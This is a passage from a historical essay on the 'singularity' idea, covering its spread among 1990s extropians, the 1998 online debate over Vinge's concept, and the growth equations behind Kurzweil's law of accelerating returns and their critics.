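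However, nearly everyone in these circles read science fiction, both those who embraced the word and those who doubted it, so shared reading can explain how the word arrived but not why some of them built a movement around it. Sullivan argued from two of Vinge's stories, set after the singularity, in which the people seem more or less ordinary and only their tools make no sense. Readers of *Analog* had met the word by 1989, and in 1994 a writer in *Science Fiction Eye* described excitement about it as an illness whose victims regarded microelectronics as a "doomed" industry.

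The word may also have been useful because it covered so much. When someone on the list asked for a glossary of singularity terms, Sandberg (1997), in *Re: REQUEST: Singularity Glossary*, suggested 21, from AI and nanotechnology to "nootropics" (drugs that improve thinking) and "hive computing". Yudkowsky's principles admitted both people who expected fast economic progress to end poverty and people who expected the whole planet to become a computer. He thought the difference should hardly affect what they did. The breadth also helped people with quite different aims talk to one another. Most transhumanists wanted to give human beings longer lives and better brains. Hans Moravec expected robots to take over from humans, yet he wrote twice for *Extropy*.

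But transhumanists already had a word for this combination of ideas, "transhumanism". Bostrom's draft FAQ of July 1998 uses it to cover superhuman AI, nanotechnology, the end of ageing and redesigned bodies in a single paragraph. More's entry for the singularity does not even mention life extension. "Transhumanism" and "extropy" named an outlook that a person could hold indefinitely, whereas "singularity" named an expected event, and people could argue about when it would happen, wait for it or try to bring it forward. Yudkowsky warned that the concept would "disintegrate" if people let the word "singularity" cover mystical ideas as well.

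Most of the dates proposed for the singularity fell within readers' lifetimes. Clemmensen's deadline was 2006, Yudkowsky's target was 2010, and Vinge's range ended in 2030. A reader who was 30 when *The Spike* appeared would be 63 in 2030 and 83 in 2050. That closeness mattered to some of them. Yudkowsky, whose four grandparents were all alive, wrote that he would like them to stay alive until the singularity arrived.

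A near date was not enough to make the idea spread. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no movement formed around the idea. More's definition has no date. Not everyone found a near date attractive, either. Vinge wrote that he would feel more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Enthusiasm and near dates went together in the record, but people may have become enthusiastic because the date was near, or they may have chosen a near date because they hoped to live to see the singularity.

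Hopes of transcendence are easy to find in these texts. One Singularitarian principle, "Apotheosis", meaning elevation to the rank of a god, promises every human being the possibility of endless growth, "life without bound, without end". Yudkowsky pointed out that 150,000 people die every day and wrote that he was working to end death, cruelty and poverty permanently. He insisted that all this had to come from technology. Later critics based their charge that the singularity is a religion mainly on such passages.

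There are two difficulties with using the hope of transcendence to explain why this particular word spread. First, extropians already hoped to live indefinitely, through cryonics and uploading, before they regularly discussed the singularity, and their lexicon already had a word, "deathism", for the acceptance of death. Second, Yudkowsky, the most committed advocate, did not stay optimistic. By 1998 he was prepared to accept that the reward for his work might be a painful death for himself and the entire human race, and he wrote that his dedication would be much the same whether the chance of a good outcome was close to nothing or 90 per cent. Such a commitment may still meet a need for meaning, which he found in the thought of humanity "giving birth to something greater", but it is hard to see it as a wish for personal immortality.

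Organisations named after the Singularity came too late to explain most of the word's spread among transhumanists. When the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, the word had probably been in More's lexicon for at least six years, and *The Spike* had been out for three. The organisations of the 1990s were named after extropy and transhumanism. They helped the term spread through the email list, which gave Broderick the discussion he turned into a book and Yudkowsky an audience to recruit from. Much of the rest depended on Yudkowsky. He wrote the essay, the principles and the plan, then helped to found the institute, which kept "Singularity" in its name until 2013.

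## The 1998 debate over what Vinge meant

Members of the Extropians' email list had been arguing about the singularity for about two years when Robin Hanson tried to find out whether the idea stood up to criticism. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about it ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore limited the discussion to Vinge's version and invited 34 people to comment, each in up to 1,500 words (Hanson, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, 1998). Thirteen people responded, including Hanson, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. Vinge replied to each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the list.

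### One word for several claims

Bostrom separated three meanings of "the singularity". "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether his definition included them all. If superhuman AI arrived and technology advanced extremely fast, but people could still predict some of the results, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or whether there would have been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but the answer determines what evidence could count against the idea.

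Sandberg had already listed three meanings of his own, which Broderick reported in his comment. In a Transcension, people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable. At an Inflexion Point, the S-shaped curve of progress starts to flatten. A prediction horizon is a date after which events become too strange for people to predict or understand. People had come to use the word so loosely that it covered both runaway acceleration and the start of a slowdown in progress.

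Some contributors blamed the word itself. Peter McCluskey thought its mathematical associations encouraged people to expect an abrupt jump rather than an S-shaped curve, and he suggested "the transcendence" instead. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, pointed out that adding a simple "resistive term", which acts like friction, to an equation can make any singularity non-singular. Vinge agreed with both that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he told McCluskey that this false suggestion was probably the name's greatest weakness. He had used "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. He repeated the point about infinity in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*.

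The clarification removed an implausible prediction but made the term less distinctive, because simple models also fail at ordinary turning points. For example, an exponential model fails at Sandberg's Inflexion Point, where nothing superhuman has to happen.

### Whether intelligence would feed on itself

Hanson took Vinge to mean that smarter entities produce even smarter ones faster. He wrote that some people imagined a single engineer working to make itself 1 per cent smarter, with each success shortening the time needed for the next. Suppose the first step takes a month and the task never gets harder. Each step then takes about 1 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many steps fit into 101 months, or less than nine years. If each step is instead 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month and growth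 is only exponential. If each step is 2 per cent harder, growth is roughly linear.

Hanson thought improvements would get harder to make, because people tend to make the easiest ones first. Teachers cover the most valuable ideas early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less to a student's productivity. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not accelerated. For decades, computers had helped engineers design better chips, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up.

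He also doubted that faster thinking would make the economy grow at a faster rate. A one-time drop in the cost of calculation would make some kinds of production cheaper, and the world economy would make a single jump. He accepted that larger economies might grow faster, an idea he explored in a growth model the same year. But that process would have been going on for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect more than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

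More agreed that AI would reach human level, which he said most people found harder to believe than what Vinge expected to follow. He doubted that superintelligence would come soon afterwards and almost automatically. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not used it to build anything smarter. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to wait for experimental results and cooperate with slower minds.

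More had even greater doubts that a superintelligence would transform the world within days or weeks. It would need money and the help of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More argued that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous, and he concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

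More used "Surge" to mean change that accelerates without a sudden break. He allowed that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. That range excludes a transformation in a few weeks, but it is so wide that the Surge is itself hard to test. His argument also depends on how long a superintelligence would need human organisations. More made an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived first, and Vinge told Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

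Another reason Sandberg gave for expecting gradual change was that developing a technology requires specialists in many fields, so a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everyone else in all of them. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from developing them.

Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, questioned how people chose their trend lines. They had first worried about population, which for a while followed a hyperbolic curve, then about energy use, and then about expansion into space. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally paid most attention to whatever was about to peak, since it was the most exciting trend of the moment, and then saw all of history as preparation for it. The logistic curve helps to explain this, because it grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, just before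 it starts to slow.

Vinge accepted the observation but thought computing deserved special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. Chislenko had anticipated this defence. He wrote that if researchers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects", and that anything better would require better designs.

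*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gave the most detailed defence of self-improvement. Yudkowsky called More's doubt about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and so had an answer. He analysed a "seed AI", a program that improves its own code. A more intelligent program can write more efficient code, and more efficient code gives it more intelligence on the same hardware. If each gain leads to a much smaller one, the program stalls. Past what he called the "Transcend Point", each gain leads to another at least as large, and the process sustains itself.

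He expected a seed AI to get stuck before it understood its own architecture, and thought this might be the last major bottleneck. In reply to More's point about cognitive scientists, he argued that people do not wire their own brains, so their failure to become smarter is weak evidence about a program that can read and rewrite itself. The same reply weakens Hanson's evidence from schools and IQ scores, which concerns minds whose basic design stays the same, but not his evidence from chip design, where better tools helped produce better tools and progress still kept to a steady pace.

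Yudkowsky subtitled the paper "A Series of Educated Guesses", and he wrote several times that More could be right. He noted that nearly all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that minds of any kind tend to get stuck there. Even so, he thought an AI could stay at that level for ten years at most. He was bolder on the email list, where he thought he could have a machine with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

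Hanson also questioned the argument for ever-faster doublings in *Staring into the Singularity*. If computer speeds doubled faster when more minds worked on them, he wrote, the doubling time should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, but it had not. He also did not expect that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make progress exponential, but not explosive.

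### Whether people could understand what followed

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. People are general systems, so he saw little reason to think that a smarter mind's ideas could not be explained to them. Sullivan compared the gap between people and superhuman minds to the gap between an old computer and a new one, which differ in speed and memory. He saw no evidence that anything differed from people in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He believed that a broad-minded person could understand whatever a superhuman mind did, "given time and data".

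A forecaster lacks those two things. Someone may be able to understand an invention once it has been explained without having had any chance of predicting it. Hanson's own example was how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought, but that was only after somebody had proposed the idea.

Hal Finney, a member of the list, addressed prediction more directly. He thought humans might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them, just as insects, which probably understand nothing, get some things right about people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and this often serves them well. Fleas and cockroaches live very successfully alongside people. Such success would be limited, since learning to avoid large animals does not protect a butterfly from pesticide.

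Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that an event is predictable to some degree whenever people have grounds to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain who would win, but people could reasonably give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. Forecasts about a world with superhuman machines might be much less reliable and still be useful.

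Nielsen then showed that a forecaster could rule out some possibilities without knowing which technologies anyone would invent. Under special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could carry messages back in time, so such signals are very probably impossible. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists had also proved that no conventional computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, and even fairly small cases are impossible in practice. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about the politics or economics of a post-Singularity world, since both are hard to forecast even today.

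Yudkowsky made the strongest case for unknowability in his comment. He wrote that when people ask how the singularity will change the world, they imagine one change and leave their other assumptions in place. Those assumptions rest on evolution, the behaviour of everyday physical objects and how mortals compete and cooperate, and he thought none of these would survive. As a test, he proposed that an argument about life after the singularity should still work when programmed into an AI that starts with no assumptions. Most forecasts about society would fail this test, but Nielsen's would do better because they depend on fundamental physics and mathematics, which even a superhuman machine could not change.

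Bostrom thought that people could predict more than Nielsen believed if they knew a superintelligence's values. He argued that its makers would choose those values and that its advanced technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and work out what sort of world would satisfy each one. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because once events were on one of these tracks, they would follow it to the end. He admitted that it might be hard to calculate, for example, which arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would feel like. His prediction also assumed that the makers would give the machine their values without serious mistakes. A forecaster would have to know who the makers were and whether they would succeed, which may be no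 easier than predicting the outcome directly.

Bostrom's practical objection to unpredictability is stronger. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not know which present actions would make it better or worse, and would have no reason to try to influence it. Sandberg had a related worry about Transcension, which he considered the most dangerous of his three versions. Many discussions ended with somebody saying that nobody could predict anything beyond the singularity, and Sandberg compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought the claim also made people feel helpless. In 2000 a member of the list wrote that most of his friends had given up predicting even their own lives a year or two ahead, and Sandberg replied that they were "really giving up their own rationality".

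Hanson quoted Sandberg's comparison and asked Vinge to disown the claim that the future was "completely unknowable". He wrote that Vinge's fans regularly scolded people for trying to analyse what would happen, and he wanted Vinge to rebuke the fans for it.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but draw on vastly more unconscious processing, so the creature would seem much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He now defended a "mild form" of the claim, in which progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from earlier progress and less knowable. He said that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds and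 that, in a soft takeoff, doing so would be a matter of life and death.

### What Vinge still claimed

Vinge reduced his concept to two points. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The second was that it would bring forms of progress that people would find "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He now treated verticality as a plausible side effect rather than part of the concept. These two points are much weaker than the dated forecast and the "opaque wall" of the 1993 paper.

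They are so weak that it is hard to say whether the event has already happened. Sullivan argued on the list that much of it had. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and he said companies already produced things too complicated for any individual mind. Vinge recalled that an audience member at the 1982 AI meeting had thought one version of the singularity took place centuries ago. When another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was a horizon that recedes as people approach it, Vinge replied that he expected a greater change than that. A child is in some sense an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the difference is too great for the image of a horizon to fit. His analogy illustrates the size of the change but gives forecasters no way to recognise it.

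Hanson readily accepted the milder wording and said the real disagreement was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would admit that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might build superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to imagine now. Vinge expected superhuman minds within decades and the transformation to take only a few years more. To support that speed, Vinge had repeated his 1993 analogy with evolution, which Hanson read as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors involved, whether brains or computers, get faster. Hanson offered two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

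Finney suggested that computers might not have mattered much yet because they still supplied only a small share of the world's total thinking power. Hanson replied that even if they came to supply nearly all of it, total computing power might double about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Vinge did not take up the argument.

Vinge did, however, rank the possibilities on 15 September 1998, while calling it "really foolish" to bet. He thought a very hard takeoff from a finely distributed computer system was most likely. His second choice was no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity, a danger he had already described in Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. Intelligence amplification, which he had considered the easier route in 1993, tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into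 a global superorganism. The ranking was of little use for planning because the top two outcomes are almost opposites and he gave no probabilities.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson was wrong to focus on a concept in Vinge's mind instead of "Earth's Singularity", which Yudkowsky considered a real event that Vinge had noticed, not invented. He was right that defining the word would not settle the matter, because whether a program can improve itself without limit does not depend on what Vinge meant. But people who disagree about which event they are predicting cannot easily compare evidence for it. Even Yudkowsky, in a message that Hanson quoted in his reply, said that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract for debate, and agreed that someone had to turn it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Mitchell Porter had made a similar proposal in his comment, for a table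 of scenarios arranged by the assumptions on which they differ.

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only participant willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that he was not alone and named Moravec and Drexler as allies. Hanson had invited both, but neither had sent a comment. Yudkowsky then wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the mathematician, the economist and the nanotechnologist each see the singularity "as if he himself had invented it". Porter joked that he had discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

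Several contributors also suspected that people believed in the singularity because they wanted to. The science-fiction writer David Brin placed the idea in a long tradition of faith in human transcendence, then said he thought a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The awfulness of the alternative does not make a singularity more likely. Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy "some kind of inner needs". Yudkowsky's comment had moved him, and he took that as a warning. Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

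Transhumanists and their friends therefore made the charge that the singularity is a vague idea themselves in 1998, in more detail than many later critics, and they kept their criticisms in circulation. An anthology that More co-edited reprinted eight of the thirteen comments, including his own and Hanson's but not Yudkowsky's, as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

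Hanson gave up on 16 September, four days before the discussion was due to end. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote. He now thought he had been wrong to assume that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon they would come and how fast the world would then change, but these were not part of the concept, and Hanson concluded that Vinge was not willing to defend them.

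## Kurzweil turns the break into a trend, 1999 to 2005

Hanson had wanted a specific model of the singularity, with assumptions that others could challenge. Soon after the 1998 debate, Ray Kurzweil began to publish one. He had started following technology trends because he thought most inventions fail from bad timing, as he wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He wanted to predict which technologies would exist by the time a product was ready.

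Kurzweil presented his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), restated it in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The 2005 book had sold 255,000 copies by 2020, according to *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a web page for its fifteenth anniversary.

### The law of accelerating returns

With this law, Kurzweil claimed that both biological and technological evolution speed up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. He added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He called the result "double" exponential growth.

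Like the NASA engineer Marc Millis, Kurzweil thought that computing advances through a chain of S-curves, as engineers replace each method when it reaches its limits. He argued that the chain adds up to continuing exponential growth. As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

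Four successful replacements are some evidence that a fifth will come. Kurzweil attributed the pattern to human ingenuity and changing markets, which he said never run out. That explains why people keep looking for a new method, but it does not guarantee that they will find one in time.

He also applied the law to technological progress in general, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. In the 2005 book he wrote that all the progress of the twentieth century was equal to about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He expected another 20 years' worth by 2014, and the same again in the seven years after that.

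The historian Michael Bess misreads these figures in *Appendix L*, a supplement to one of his books. He continues the sequence by halving: 14 years, 7, 3.5, and so on. By the fifteenth step, about 27 years in the future, a century's worth of change happens in roughly eight hours. Bess calls this absurd and attributes it to exponential growth, but intervals that keep halving describe hyperbolic growth. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the successive steps take about 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4, and the fifteenth still takes almost a year. The mistake is easy to make from Kurzweil's "fourteen, then seven" because the first two steps are similar on both curves.

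### A singularity without a wall

Kurzweil used "singularity" for a span of time that his model covers, whereas Vinge had used it for a point where existing models fail. In 2001 Kurzweil still called it a "rupture in the fabric of human history", but he also wrote that, mathematically, there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth would merely look infinite to people who had not enhanced their own minds. By 2005 he described the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life.

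Kurzweil also changed his view of what people could know about the singularity. He had ended his first book, in the 1980s, at the point where machines become as intelligent as people, because he found it hard to see further. Two decades later he thought people could reason about life after the singularity, and that those who merged with their machines could follow the change as it happened.

More helped to make the distinction explicit in a written exchange, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), where he separated three meanings of "Singularity". The first was a "wall", or prediction horizon. The second, which he associated with Moravec, was that superintelligent AI follows immediately after human-level AI and leaves people behind. The third was his own Surge, which he now described as a fast but continuous passage to a "posthuman" condition without ageing.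 He expected only the Surge, and thought it compatible with a receding horizon like the one Lorrey had suggested in 1998. Kurzweil replied that a wall would require infinite change, whereas a surge was compatible with exponential growth, and he called the surge the conservative view.

He nevertheless dated the singularity to 2045. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, which means conversing so well that judges take it for a person. The singularity would come later because biotechnology, nanotechnology, brain research and other trends needed time to mature. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes the scale he has in mind, a billionfold increase in effective human intelligence through merging with machines. Kurzweil chose that round number. His curve does not change shape in 2045, and a threshold of a millionfold or a trillionfold would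 have given another date.

### What one more piece of knowledge is worth

Kurzweil's exchange with More includes the equations behind the law, along with an argument about them that he had had with Moravec in 1999. The model has three quantities. V is computing power for a given cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Without the constants:

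V = W and dW/dt = V, so dW/dt = W.

Both quantities therefore grow exponentially and never become infinite.

Moravec thought the first assumption too pessimistic. One discovery might let a program get the same result with half the computation, and another might double the computing that engineers get from the same number of components. Together they give a fourfold gain, and ten independent improvements of this kind give a gain of 1,024. In Kurzweil's version, the tenth improvement adds no more than the first. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, therefore tried V = exp(W), in which each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power:

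dW/dt = exp(W), which gives W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t.

Here t is negative and rises to zero, where computing power becomes infinite. This is the curve 1/x again. Moravec noted that it might be mistaken for an exponential around t = −1.

In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people add to knowledge (W) at a steady pace while computers contribute more as computing power (V) grows, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0. While computers contribute little, this is almost exactly an ordinary exponential, which Moravec identified with Moore's law. If that exponential doubles every two years, then nearly nine years before V becomes infinite, computers contribute 5 per cent as much as people do, and computing power is only 5 per cent above the old trend. Two years before, computers contribute as much as people do, and computing power is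 twice the trend. A forecaster who extended the trend would get almost no warning from the data, although one who tracked the computers' share of the research might get some.

Moravec did not trust V = exp(W) either, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He and Kurzweil agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic, and they looked for the weakest assumption that would still produce an infinity. Moravec tried V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. If dW/dt = W², then W = 1/(T − t), which is infinite at the date T. With steady human effort added, the solution becomes W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2.

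In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he later showed that knowledge becomes infinite on a finite date if its growth is proportional to any power of knowledge above 1, not just the square. A power only slightly above 1 delays that date. Suppose that knowledge starts out growing at a rate that would double it every two years. After about 29 years, a power of 0.9 has multiplied it by only 1,024, with growth slowing in percentage terms. A power of exactly 1 has multiplied it by 22,000, and a power of 1.1 has made it infinite.

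Kurzweil concluded that the difference between wall and surge came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". The assumption is about how much each addition to knowledge helps people and machines find more. Neither equation gives a reason to favour an exponent above 1 over one below it. When members of the Extropians' list discussed Moravec's page in November 1999, Hal Finney objected that the growth of knowledge was unlikely to stay proportional to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

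Kurzweil's statements about the power do not quite agree. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he wrote that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", which is Moravec's argument against V = W. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, he kept V = W as a conservative assumption. He rejected the infinite solutions because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But a double exponential also eventually passes any finite limit, so the finiteness of matter and energy cannot be a reason to prefer it at the dates that matter.

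### The double exponential

To get from an exponential to a double exponential, Kurzweil added spending on computing, N, which he assumed grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to N × V. In 2001 and 2002 he gave the solution as (a^(bt))^(ct), where a, b and c are constants, and called it a double exponential.

The expression is not a double exponential, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, giving a^(bct²). For example, 2^(t²) and the double exponential 2^(2^t) both equal 65,536 at t = 4, but at t = 10 the first has 31 digits and the second has 309.

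The mistake was in solving the equation, not in the equation itself. If N = e^(kt), then dW/dt is proportional to e^(kt) × W, and the solution is an exponential whose exponent is also exponential. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives this solution.

A less obvious problem is that the equation does not match the law as Kurzweil put it in words. He wrote that people spend more on a technology because it has become more effective, which makes spending depend on knowledge, but in the equation spending depends only on the date. If spending rose with even a small power of knowledge, the total power would exceed 1 and growth would become infinite. Kurzweil noticed this for the case in which resources grow in proportion to knowledge, which is how he explained V = W² to More. The feedback in his law therefore leads to a wall, and he obtained a surge by replacing that feedback with a fixed growth rate.

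His dates do not depend on any of this algebra, because he took them from a formula fitted to his 49 machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000, the formula's exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, it is about 16.03, which gives 1.1 × 10^16. In 2002 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula passes that figure late in 2023, the year he predicted a $1,000 computer would match a brain. By 2005 he had halved the estimate but kept the date. This was reasonable because the formula has computing power doubling in less than a year around 2023, so halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. Even his figure for simulating every neuron in detail, 10^19,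 moves the date only to about 2031.

The second level of exponential growth has little effect on that forecast but a large effect on later ones. If computing power had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2026 instead of 2023. It would buy 10^26, enough to match all human brains together, in about 2066 instead of Kurzweil's 2049.

Kurzweil also changed what he counted when his forecast began in 2000. From then on, he assumed simple calculations like those in a neural network, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He estimated that this change was equivalent to about six years of progress.

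A good fit to twentieth-century data cannot settle whether growth is heading for a wall. A hyperbolic curve can match the formula exactly in 1900, 1950 and 2000 and stay within a factor of two of it throughout the century. Machines of the same period often differed by more than that. This curve, which corresponds to a power of about 1.04, reaches infinity around 2040. The evidence Kurzweil offered for a surge therefore fits Moravec's wall nearly as well.

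### The missing knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Amit Patel objected on his blog that September, writing in *singularity is near* (2005), "Exponential curves do not have knees." He quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had pointed out that if the curve is plotted again five years later, the apparent knee will also have moved forward five years.

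The physicist Theodore Modis made the same point with graphs in *The Singularity Myth*, his review of the book (Modis, 2006). He drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

One of Patel's commenters suggested that the knee is where a technology starts to affect most people's daily lives, though he admitted this was a shaky basis for prediction. Kurzweil answered similarly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), agreeing that an exponential looks the same everywhere but arguing that its consequences vary along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The same eightfold increase changed the world when it took the internet from 10 million computers to 80 million.

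This preserves the idea of a threshold but makes it depend on what people do with the technology, and the growth curve does not show where it lies. Kurzweil's parable of a lake illustrates the problem. Lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of the lake when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The last few doublings are dramatic because the lake has a definite size, which also stops the growth once the lake is covered.

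### Milestones and ceilings

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" covers a much longer period, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each event to the next against how many years ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

Such a line means that each gap between events is roughly a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. If the fraction is a half, an event four billion years ago is followed by others two billion, one billion and half a billion years ago, and infinitely many fit in before today. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his site The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly reproduced a version of the graph that the journalist Kevin Drum had extended to the present. In that version, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin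 could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded the same about his own time.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a line can be extended into the future only when the time axis is linear. He said the chart was meant to show only that change had accelerated. His objection to the extension is fair, but the chart is weak evidence even of acceleration. Each event's successor must also lie in the past, so an event from 50 years ago can have a gap of at most 50 years after it. A historian who simply remembered recent events in more detail would produce much the same slope.

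Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked the milestones to suit his case. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend in the combined data.

Modis had collected these lists himself and did not think they could support the conclusions drawn from them. Of his fourteen lists, one came without dates, which he supplied, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve heavily influenced both of these lists. One list came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average that Modis had calculated from thirteen of the others. The milestones were therefore less hand-picked than critics usually claim, but the fifteen lists were not independent of one another.

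Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. He expected every such trend to turn into an S-curve, and used past cases to estimate how far away the ceiling was. When people began to speak of a population explosion, world population was between 8 and 28 per cent of the ceiling he expected. The equivalent figure was 10 per cent for American oil production and about 3 per cent for Moore's law. He concluded that any trend at its "knee" has less than a hundredfold growth left. Computing power would then level off below 10^25 calculations per second, while Kurzweil expected it to reach 10^50 and beyond.

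This estimate depends on where the knee is placed, which Modis had just shown to be a matter of judgement. Modis also based his ceiling for Moore's law on forecasts of when it would end. Kurzweil agreed that there were limits but placed them after the singularity, and he treated the S-curves of single technologies as stages in a longer rise. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) countered that such a series is itself part of a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Both men therefore expected a ceiling but disagreed about its height, which is very hard to estimate from data on the early part of a curve.

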